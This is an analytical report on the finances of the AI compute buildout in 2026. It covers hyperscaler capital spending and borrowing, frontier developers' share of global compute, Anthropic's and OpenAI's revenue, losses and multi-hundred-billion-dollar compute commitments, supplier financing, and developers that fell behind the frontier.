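Microsoft's position is much stronger. Between April and June, its operations generated $55.4 billion in cash, and it spent $35.8 billion in cash, or 65% of that amount, on property and equipment. It also returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. The company expects its free cash flow to remain positive in the financial year ending in June 2027.

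The companies don't all calculate free cash flow the same way. Meta subtracts the principal it repays on finance leases, and Microsoft does not. Microsoft's new estimates of how long its buildings last will partly close this gap, because they lead it to classify more leases as operating leases, and payments on those reduce operating cash flow. The change has lowered Microsoft's reported capital expenditure, but it will also tend to lower its reported free cash flow.

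A profitable company can have negative free cash flow while it expands quickly, because it pays for equipment up front but records most of the expense later as depreciation. Amazon's operating profit in the September quarter was $28.1 billion, and its operating margin was the highest it has ever reported. But if spending keeps growing faster than cash from operations, a company has to find money elsewhere.

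Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak in its current financial year, which ends in May 2027, and the next one. It has pledged to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

Oracle plans to expand its data centres over the same period. 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that it will deliver another 7 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, for a total of more than 10 gigawatts by mid-2028. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, 7 gigawatts would cost $266 billion. Oracle can keep its pledge only if financing it has already arranged, its own cash, landlords or customers cover nearly all of that cost.

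### Bonds, shares and long commitments

The five hyperscalers issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24 (2026). The same article cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that their debt will grow by another $400 billion in 2027. The article also gives an interest rate of about 11%, which is hard to believe because SpaceX, a riskier borrower, is leasing chips at 8.28%.

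Amazon's quarterly interest expense more than tripled in a year, from $538 million to $1.7 billion, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). That is still only about 6% of its operating profit, so Amazon has plenty of room to borrow more.

Even very profitable companies are now selling shares. In the September quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares. The total is more than four times its $9.1 billion cash shortfall, so Alphabet seems to have been raising money for future spending.

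In October, Meta began offering about $35 billion of ordinary shares and convertible preferred shares. It plans to sell up to $60 billion more from early 2027, after it creates a new class of non-voting shares. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom indicated that they might buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. All three make chips or related equipment for AI data centres, so Meta could raise money from some of the companies it pays for hardware.

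Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their customers, is risky because a fall in demand would hurt both. If Meta cut its chip orders, its suppliers would lose sales, and their Meta shares might fall at the same time. The suppliers' $5 billion stake in Meta is too small for this risk to matter much.

Besides their debt, the companies have committed to large future purchases and leases. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Some of these commitments extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Meta had about $825 billion of commitments in October, up from nearly $700 billion in July. Meta's figure includes rented cloud capacity, which will not become capital expenditure. Still, each company's total is more than five times what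 it plans to invest in 2026.

Hood told investors in July that Microsoft could slow its spending if demand weakened, because most of it goes on processors, which the company can order at fairly short notice. She said it could also delay construction or leave buildings partly empty. But a company can cut back only on equipment it hasn't yet promised to buy, and the commitments at Alphabet and Meta suggest that they have less flexibility than chip delivery times imply.

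Companies may also take longer to repay the money they borrow for chips than the chips last. Suppose a hypothetical company sells $10 billion of 20-year bonds at 5% to buy chips that last six years. It would pay $500 million in interest each year and repay the $10 billion at the end of the 20 years. A five-year loan at the same rate, repaid in equal yearly payments, would cost about $2.3 billion a year.

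If the chips bring in $2.5 billion a year after running costs, the company has $2 billion left after paying interest on the bonds. It should set aside about $1.7 billion of that each year, because in six years the chips will be worthless and it will still owe the full $10 billion. If it spends the money instead and borrows another $10 billion for each new generation, it will owe $30 billion after 12 years and have only one generation of working chips.

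With long-dated debt, a company doesn't have to find new lenders during a slump. Hyperscalers can repay it from advertising, software or retail revenue, so their lenders don't depend on what the chips earn. A newcomer without such a business can offer lenders little except the chips and its customers' contracts. Its lenders have good reason to demand repayment before the chips lose their value, so it needs much more cash each year to use the same hardware.

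### Forecasts for 2027 and investors' reactions

By August 2026, analysts expected the five companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America forecast of up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than the cash the companies would generate. Alphabet has said only that its spending will "increase significantly" in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

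Analysts first expected Alphabet to spend $82 billion in its 2027 financial year, but by August 2026 they expected $301 billion. They had also raised their forecasts by 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. The average increase across the five companies was 183%, compared with 33% over the previous decade.

Those percentages show how much analysts have revised their forecasts, and the forecasts for 2027 could still be wrong. Analysts mostly raised them in response to the companies' own spending plans. In July, for example, Amazon raised its forecast for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet raised the top of its range from $190 billion to $205 billion. If the companies cut their plans, analysts will lower their forecasts just as readily.

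*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a September forecast by a London research firm that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. If that covers the three years from 2026, it averages $600 billion a year, well below the $720 billion or more that the four already plan to invest in 2026. Either the forecast covers a shorter period or it was too low and soon went out of date.

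Investors have become less patient. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said in July that investors' focus had shifted from how much companies could spend to what they would earn from it, according to NDTV Profit. Meta's shares fell about 7% the day after its October results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% in the first session after its results. Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading. Shares of Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, ended roughly unchanged.

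Concern about spending doesn't explain all of this. Alphabet's advertising growth had slowed, and its profit fell 25%, partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on its investments in other companies. Amazon had given a cautious sales forecast for the fourth quarter. Investors had welcomed Amazon's results in July, when it raised its spending plan and reported faster cloud growth. Its cloud business grew even faster in the September quarter, so strong growth no longer guarantees that investors will accept heavy spending.

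In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020. Customers were more positive. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. But the survey came before the autumn's results, and keeping a budget commits a customer to much less than the growth the hyperscalers are planning for.

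If a hyperscaler cut its spending, the effect on frontier competition would depend on which chips it stopped buying. Google and Meta could protect their own frontier developers by first giving up growth in their cloud or advertising systems. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from hyperscalers, so they would have to rely on their contracts to keep it.

### How much of the compute frontier developers use

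By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's working supply. It describes this estimate as more tentative than its usual data.

The calculation starts with how many of the 20 million chips were running, since cloud companies need time to install new ones. The working stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six months.

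Epoch AI then estimated each developer's share separately, using very different evidence:

- **OpenAI** disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converted this to compute using the specifications of the chips it thought OpenAI was renting.
- **Anthropic** had 1.4 gigawatts, according to an internal memo at OpenAI, its main rival. Its reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's, which suggests less compute, unless its spending rose sharply late in the year.
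- **SpaceXAI** is easier to estimate because its two Colossus data centres held most of its chips, equal to about 550,000 H100s.
- **Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs** share their parent companies' fleets. Epoch AI assumed that each used roughly half, which is little more than a guess.

The OpenAI figure has some independent support. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. At $2 an hour each, that would rent about 900,000 H100s for the year, which is between the roughly 400,000 OpenAI had at the start and the 1.7 million it had at the end.

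The five developers probably account for less than half of the working stock, though not by a wide margin. The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of a stock of 16 million or 51% of a stock of 12 million. But if the stock were 12 million, fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips would have been running too, so the true share would be lower than 51%. The high ends of the five ranges add up to 8.8 million, or 55% of the larger stock, but all five estimates are unlikely to be too low by that much at once.

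The total also depends on whether it includes chips that the developers don't control. Microsoft and other cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and run them on such chips. Including these would add as much as another 5% of the world's supply.

Developers without frontier models used some of the remaining chips, and other companies used some to serve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chips also went to recommendation systems, image and video generators, robotics and biology. If a new frontier developer could outbid these users, it wouldn't have to wait for factories to make more chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic can bid for the same chips, and they have much more revenue than most newcomers.

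Both companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The global stock tripled in 2025, and owners installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. Since hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew only 70% in the same year, most of the growth in compute must have come from getting more computation per dollar or spending a larger share on AI chips.

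In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. If three or four developers were growing that fast, they would take over the rest of the world's compute sooner.

After that, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Quadrupling that supply every year would mean buying about four times as much new compute each year as the year before. Even if performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so growth at that pace would soon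 be impossible unless AI had sped up the whole economy.

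## Whether developers' revenue covers their compute bills

The hyperscalers can recover what they spend on chips for OpenAI and Anthropic only if those two developers keep paying their compute bills for many years. Whether the developers can do so depends on how much revenue each model brings in before a better one replaces it, and on how much more the next model costs.

### How profitable models can add up to a loss

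Suppose a developer spends a year developing each model and then sells it for a year. Suppose also that each model's revenue, minus inference costs, is twice its development cost, and that each model costs four times as much to develop as the one before.

| Year | Earned from the model on sale | Spent on the next model | Cash for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | $1 billion (A) | −$1 billion |
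| 2 | $2 billion (A) | $4 billion (B) | −$2 billion |
| 3 | $8 billion (B) | $16 billion (C) | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $32 billion (C) | $64 billion (D) | −$32 billion |

Every model doubles the money that went into it, yet the company's losses grow each year because it is always paying for a model much more expensive than the one it is selling. From the second year on, the rule is:

cash for the year = development cost of the model on sale × (*r* − *g*)

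Here *r* is what a model earns per dollar of its development cost, and *g* is its successor's development cost divided by its own. If *r* is 2 and *g* is 4, the company loses $2 for every dollar it spent developing its current model. If *g* were 1.5, the company would make a profit every year with the same models.

The losses end as soon as the developer stops raising its spending. Suppose it spends $16 billion on model D, the same as on C. It still earns $32 billion from C in the fourth year, so it has $16 billion left over, more than the $11 billion it lost over the first three years.

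The outcome is much worse if sales stop growing after the developer has spent $64 billion on D. If D earns only $32 billion, the same as C, it recovers half its cost. Even if the developer then stopped developing models, it would end the fifth year $11 billion behind.

Whether a model earns back its cost also depends on how long it stays on sale. At a steady rate of sales, each of these models earns back its cost in six months. If a rival releases a better model after four months and all the customers leave, the developer recovers only two-thirds of the cost.

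### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its share prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. In the table, the half-year revenue and compute figures come from Tom's Hardware, the half-year operating losses from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and the third-quarter revenue and operating loss from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

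| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | About $9.8 billion |
| Compute for serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | – |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | $1.73 |

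The third-quarter compute figure follows from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which reports that compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier.

Anthropic's models have clearly paid for themselves so far. In the first half of 2026, the company had $10.7 billion left after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partners' fees. Its entire compute bill for the second half of 2025 was about $5 billion. Even if Anthropic had spent that whole amount on developing the models it sold in the next six months, those models would have earned it back twice over. This comparison leaves out researchers' pay.

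The company as a whole fell just short of breaking even because it was already paying for the next models. Compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half, about five times as much as a year earlier. Staff and other costs brought research and development spending to about $9.7 billion. Administration and other expenses exceeded the roughly $1 billion that remained, so the company made a loss. In the example's terms, *r* was only slightly higher than *g*.

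Research costs are harder to separate from the cost of sales at Anthropic than at an ordinary software company, which can sell a product for years after developing it. An AI developer that stopped research would soon have little to sell. Models released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. In the first half, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers. OnlyCFO calculates that it would have kept about 55 cents if half of its research and development spending, an arbitrary share, had also counted as a cost of those sales.

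Anthropic generated $3.4 billion of cash after capital expenditure in the half-year, despite a reported net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is a poor measure of whether it can pay its bills, because about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

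The third-quarter operating loss also overstates the problem. It includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But compute costs rose about 77% from the second quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from its second-quarter peak of $2.08, partly because Anthropic had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

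The share sale in November gave Anthropic much more time before its revenue has to cover its compute bills. It sold shares at $83 each, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many as were on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to Anthropic's founders for their own shares. Suppliers and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. That left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

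Anthropic may need much of that money. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that led the sale, expects the company to take until 2030 to generate positive free cash flow over a full year. Its surplus in early 2026 came before most of its large compute contracts had begun.

### OpenAI's losses and the problem of comparing revenue

OpenAI has not published accounts, but it gave investors its third-quarter results on November 10. Revenue rose about 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter.

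OpenAI's revenue doesn't cover its compute spending. It expected revenue of about $35 billion for all of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (2026), and Epoch AI puts its compute spending for the year at about $50 billion. That is 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, compared with $1.77 at Anthropic over the first nine months.

These figures don't show whether each OpenAI model's revenue covers its costs, because the company doesn't disclose how much it spends on serving customers and how much on developing new models. It has many more users who pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly ChatGPT users. Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access in the first half, about 7% of its compute bill. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT, but the results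 are still unclear.

Sales through cloud companies make Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures hard to compare. Suppose a business pays Amazon or Microsoft $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20 and passes on $80. Anthropic would record revenue of $100 and an expense of $20, while OpenAI would record revenue of $80. Both developers would receive $80, but Anthropic's reported revenue would be 25% higher.

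Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In early October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion, down from the $70 billion in earlier reports. The higher figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The counting method matters for Anthropic's figures because the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

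At the end of September, Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion. There are three ways to compare it with OpenAI's:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As each company counts it | $71 billion | $50 billion |
| Partners' sales in full for both | $71 billion | $70 billion |
| Partners' fees deducted for both | About $59 billion | $50 billion |

The $59 billion is a rough estimate. Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, so they were at least 17% of its revenue. The estimate deducts that 17%. Investors who tried to convert the companies' figures concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately. Still, the gap between the two companies is probably smaller than the reported figures suggest.

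Anthropic's method of counting partners' sales in full doesn't affect profit, because it adds the same amount to revenue and expenses. OpenAI's loss would therefore still be $10.9 billion if it used that method. Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit, on its own adjusted measure, was about $2.5 billion, or about 15% of revenue according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

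*Hyperscaler-Aktien nach dem OpenAI-Schock* reports that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly higher than two months before and almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Anthropic's had reached $81 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's figures fit the dangerous case in the example, where sales stall while the company is still paying for more expensive models, although two flat months don't prove that it has stopped growing.

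OpenAI can still raise money. It raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. But the $11 billion only roughly matches its operating loss in the third quarter.

### What price cuts do to the payback

The two companies are competing on price as well as quality. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other OpenAI models. In September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Its Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Anthropic attributes the savings to both lower prices and greater efficiency, and says it preserved its margins.

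When prices fall, a developer that keeps the same percentage margin has less money for the next model unless it sells more. Suppose a task costs the customer $1, and serving it costs Anthropic 15 cents. If both figures fall by 40%, Anthropic still keeps 85% of the price, but that is now 51 cents instead of 85. It has to sell two-thirds more tasks to earn as much as before, or 89% more if its serving costs don't fall.

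Customers may well buy that much more. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites July figures from Vercel, a software company that offers Claude to developers. The average price per token fell 13.6% and the number of tokens rose 59%, so spending rose 37%. Some of that growth would have happened without a lower price, because people were already using AI for more and more work. One company's customers are also a small sample, and OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn despite its price cuts.

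Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models can do most business tasks equally well, so customers choose the cheapest. If that is right, a developer can be at the frontier and still earn too little from each model to pay for the next. Anthropic's growth suggests that many customers will still pay more for a better model, at least for writing software.

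### Buying compute before the demand arrives

Developers have to guess how much compute they will need long before they know how much they can sell. Anthropic books most of its capacity more than a year ahead, much of it under take-or-pay contracts, but most of its customers pay only for what they use and can cut back quickly.

A developer with revenue of $10 billion that expects tenfold growth in the next year might book $60 billion of compute. Revenue of $100 billion would cover that and leave $40 billion for everything else, but if revenue grew only fivefold, to $50 billion, the developer would be $10 billion short of its compute bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a company that had bought compute for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if it grew fivefold a year instead.

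Booking too little compute also costs money. If the developer prepared for only half the eventual demand, it would have to turn customers away or buy expensive capacity at short notice. Anthropic had to buy such capacity in the third quarter. A delayed data centre has the same effect, and the developer can't make up the lost sales later if customers have moved to a rival.

Take-or-pay contracts would make a slump worse for every developer. A developer that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by leaving them idle, so it has reason to accept nearly any price from customers. If several developers overestimated demand at the same time, they could push prices far below the cost of the compute they had rented.

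### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they come from different dates and count different things.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September 29, from a confidential draft | Spending over ten years, about 80% of it owed regardless of use |
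| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the October 26 prospectus | Named deals, adding together minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

MarketWatch separately arrived at a total of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating that figure as a fixed debt or an update of the $518 billion. The $807 billion includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's TPU chips and at least $20 billion for AMD's. Without those two items, the named deals total about $637 billion.

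Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is higher than $807 billion, even though it leaves out the TPU and AMD plans because neither contract commits the company to a fixed amount. The total includes $451.2 billion of future payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by the end of September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Adding the TPU and AMD plans would bring Anthropic's expected purchases to more than $1 trillion.

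Anthropic owes more than $400 billion for compute almost regardless of demand, according to two estimates that use different methods. One is 80 per cent of $518 billion, or about $414 billion. The other is the $441.7 billion of signed compute contracts that AIStockWire classes as non-cancellable.

The yearly bill matters more than the total, because the contracts run for different lengths of time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost $103 billion a year on average. Spreading each contract evenly over its term, except for SpaceX's, gives that figure:

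| Supplier | Contract | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, at $3.1 billion a month once fully delivered | $37 billion |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in leases over five years | $32 billion |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion until July 2033 | $16 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion until April 2036 | $11 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion until May 2033 | $7 billion |

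The $103 billion estimate is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion. By October, sales growth alone had reduced the ratio to about 1.3, with revenue running at $81 billion a year. The estimate overstates what Anthropic owes in the near future, because Anthropic pays for capacity as suppliers deliver it, and they will deliver much of it later.

Under Anthropic's payment schedule, about $69.8 billion is due in the year from October 2026, less than October's run rate. Another $378 billion is due from October 2027 through the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. The remaining payments extend to 2045.

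Observer reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. A compute bill of $116 billion would be about 60% of that, close to the 58% of revenue it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. So the commitments are roughly in proportion to Anthropic's expected growth. But Anthropic has to achieve most of that growth, and the $116 billion excludes the estimated spending on TPUs and AMD chips.

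Understanding AI describes two possibilities: Anthropic keeps growing and pays easily, or demand is nearly saturated and it struggles to pay. The second would not bankrupt it quickly. If revenue stopped at $81 billion a year while the compute bill rose to $116 billion, and marketing and partners' fees still took 19% of revenue, Anthropic would be short by about $50 billion a year before paying its other expenses. Its $230 billion would then last less than five years.

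If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could save money by ending the SpaceX rental on 90 days' notice or by subletting capacity, if anyone wanted it. But the cause would probably be a weaker market overall, so the rent it could charge would be low too. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

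### What OpenAI has promised to pay

By December 4, 2026, OpenAI had promised its cloud and chip suppliers more than $730 billion. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) lists $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, $22 billion for CoreWeave and $20 billion for Cerebras, which makes large AI chips. Some of these amounts are maximums, and the contracts run for five to eight years.

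OpenAI's spending plans give a different total because they include compute it has not yet ordered. In February, the company told investors it would spend about $600 billion. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a new figure of $750 billion by 2030. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), a presentation from the same month put the bill at $856 billion and projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion of cash.

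AIStockWire counted both companies' signed contracts the same way and found that OpenAI has committed to spend about 15 times its revenue run rate, and Anthropic about 8 times. This could become a problem for OpenAI as soon as 2027, when its roughly five-year contract with Oracle starts. That contract averages $60 billion a year, more than all of OpenAI's current revenue.

OpenAI may be able to cancel more of its contracts than Anthropic can, but outsiders can't tell because public documents don't give cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts. Investors saw a risk to its suppliers too. On the Friday they learned that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, Oracle's shares fell 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras's 17.7%. Shares in Microsoft, which has much more business from other sources, fell 3.7%.

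### When suppliers pay their own customers

Much of the money behind these commitments came from the companies that will receive it. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, owns nearly 15% of it, and may invest up to $15 billion more. Google has invested about $23 billion, owns around 13%, and has committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Nvidia bought $10 billion of the shares Anthropic sold privately in November, and Microsoft and AMD also took part. By late 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and held 27% of the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

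A hypothetical example shows why suppliers might want to invest in their customers. A chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's chips. If those chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and a gross profit of $6 billion. It also owns $10 billion of shares, but its cash has fallen by only $4 billion.

The chip maker has bought its stake in the developer at less than half price if the developer succeeds. But if the developer fails, the shares are worthless, and the chip maker has in effect given away chips that it reported as ordinary sales. Investors who looked only at the chip maker's revenue would have overestimated how many customers could pay with their own money.

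Suppliers can also help developers finance compute without buying shares in them. In a deal called Big Sky, a company created for the deal borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which sells the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. Broadcom also backed a second deal, worth $63 billion. Its backing lets lenders rely on Broadcom's credit instead of Anthropic's, which rating agencies placed one step below investment grade.

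Anthropic is the best evidence that this kind of finance lets a firm without capital reach the frontier. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it still owned very little hardware in 2026. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only $9.4 billion to reach the frontier, according to a SemiAnalysis calculation quoted by thezvi. Suppliers had bought the buildings and chips, and Anthropic paid for them largely from its revenue.

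A new firm couldn't necessarily do the same. Anthropic started when frontier models cost much less, and it could show suppliers several generations of good models before asking for the largest contracts. Even though it spent little of the $141 billion, the cash helped persuade suppliers that it could honour commitments of hundreds of billions. A developer without products would have to rely on its founders' reputations to earn that trust.

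The help makes developers dependent on companies that are also their rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Their marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in early 2026. Some of the money also depends on the supplier's deliveries. Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon provides compute and closes 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

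Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its compute bill was about $18.8 billion. So far, Anthropic is mostly not an example of what critics call circular deals, in which a supplier's investment comes back to it as payment for compute. Amazon's investments, including what it may still add, come to less than a third of the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon, and Google's come to a little over a third of the minimum it owes Google. Public investors also bought about three times as many Anthropic shares in November as the suppliers did.

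Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue for the year came from companies that broke its rules, mainly by using Claude's answers to train competing models. If it stopped these companies, it would lose that revenue.

The criticism fits OpenAI better. Its 2026 revenue will fall about $15 billion short of its compute bill, so investors have to pay the difference, and some of them are its suppliers. Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in early 2026, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips, mostly through cloud companies. OpenAI also finances a supplier, Cerebras. It lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds rights to buy its shares, so part of what OpenAI gains from Cerebras's growth comes from its own orders.

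Supplier finance can also shrink when a developer needs it most. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI replaced a letter of intent for $100 billion, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Anthropic warns that it could lose capacity it has contracted for if its partners can't borrow enough to buy the chips. Its $230 billion in cash would offer some protection, because it could pay for part of the hardware itself.

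## How far developers with less money fall behind

Anthropic reached the frontier largely on other companies' hardware and has stayed there. Few of the other developers that have tried since 2022 have both reached the frontier and stayed. The table lists twelve of the developers that have tried, with their publicly reported fundraising, rounded. For Meta and Amazon, it instead gives planned capital expenditure for 2026, which covers much more than frontier models.

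The lags in days come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Each counts the days from when a closed model (one available only through its developer's service) first reached a given score to when an open-weight model with that score came out.

| Developer | Money | High point | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | Inflection-2.5 (March 2024), close to GPT-4 on its own tests | Microsoft hired most of the staff in March 2024; the rest turned to business software |
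| Adept | About $415 million | Fuyu-Heavy (January 2024), a model for text and images | Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | About $190 million | Popular chatbots on its own models | Google hired its founders in August 2024 |
| Mistral | About €2.8 billion by September 2025 | Mistral Large (February 2024), second to GPT-4 on its own tests | Independent; behind the frontier |
| xAI | Roughly $40 billion, including debt | Grok 4 (July 2025), briefly level with the best | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
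| Meta | $135–145 billion planned for 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), 71 days behind | Restarted in 2025; its main models are now closed |
| Amazon | About $220 billion planned for 2026 | Ergo (December 2026), 175 days behind | Also sells compute and rivals' models |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | No public model by the end of 2025 | Put research before products |
| Thinking Machines | About $2 billion in its first round | Inkling (July 2026), open-weight | Independent |
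| Reflection AI | About $2 billion by October 2025 | No frontier model by the end of 2025 | Announced plans for an open-weight frontier model |
| DeepSeek | Undisclosed, from its parent hedge fund | R1 (January 2025), 130 days behind | Still releases open-weight models |
| Moonshot | Over $1 billion in one 2024 round | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026), 64 days behind | Has the best open-weight model |

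The three companies that dropped out in 2024 did so in much the same way. A large technology company hired the founders and paid to license the technology, but didn't buy the company. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, and Google paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal.

Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 came close to GPT-4 with 40% of GPT-4's training compute. But GPT-4 was a year old by then, and Inflection still had to fund a successor. Adept said that it would have had to spend much of its attention on fundraising to continue. Character.AI said that other developers' models had become good enough that it no longer needed to train everything itself.

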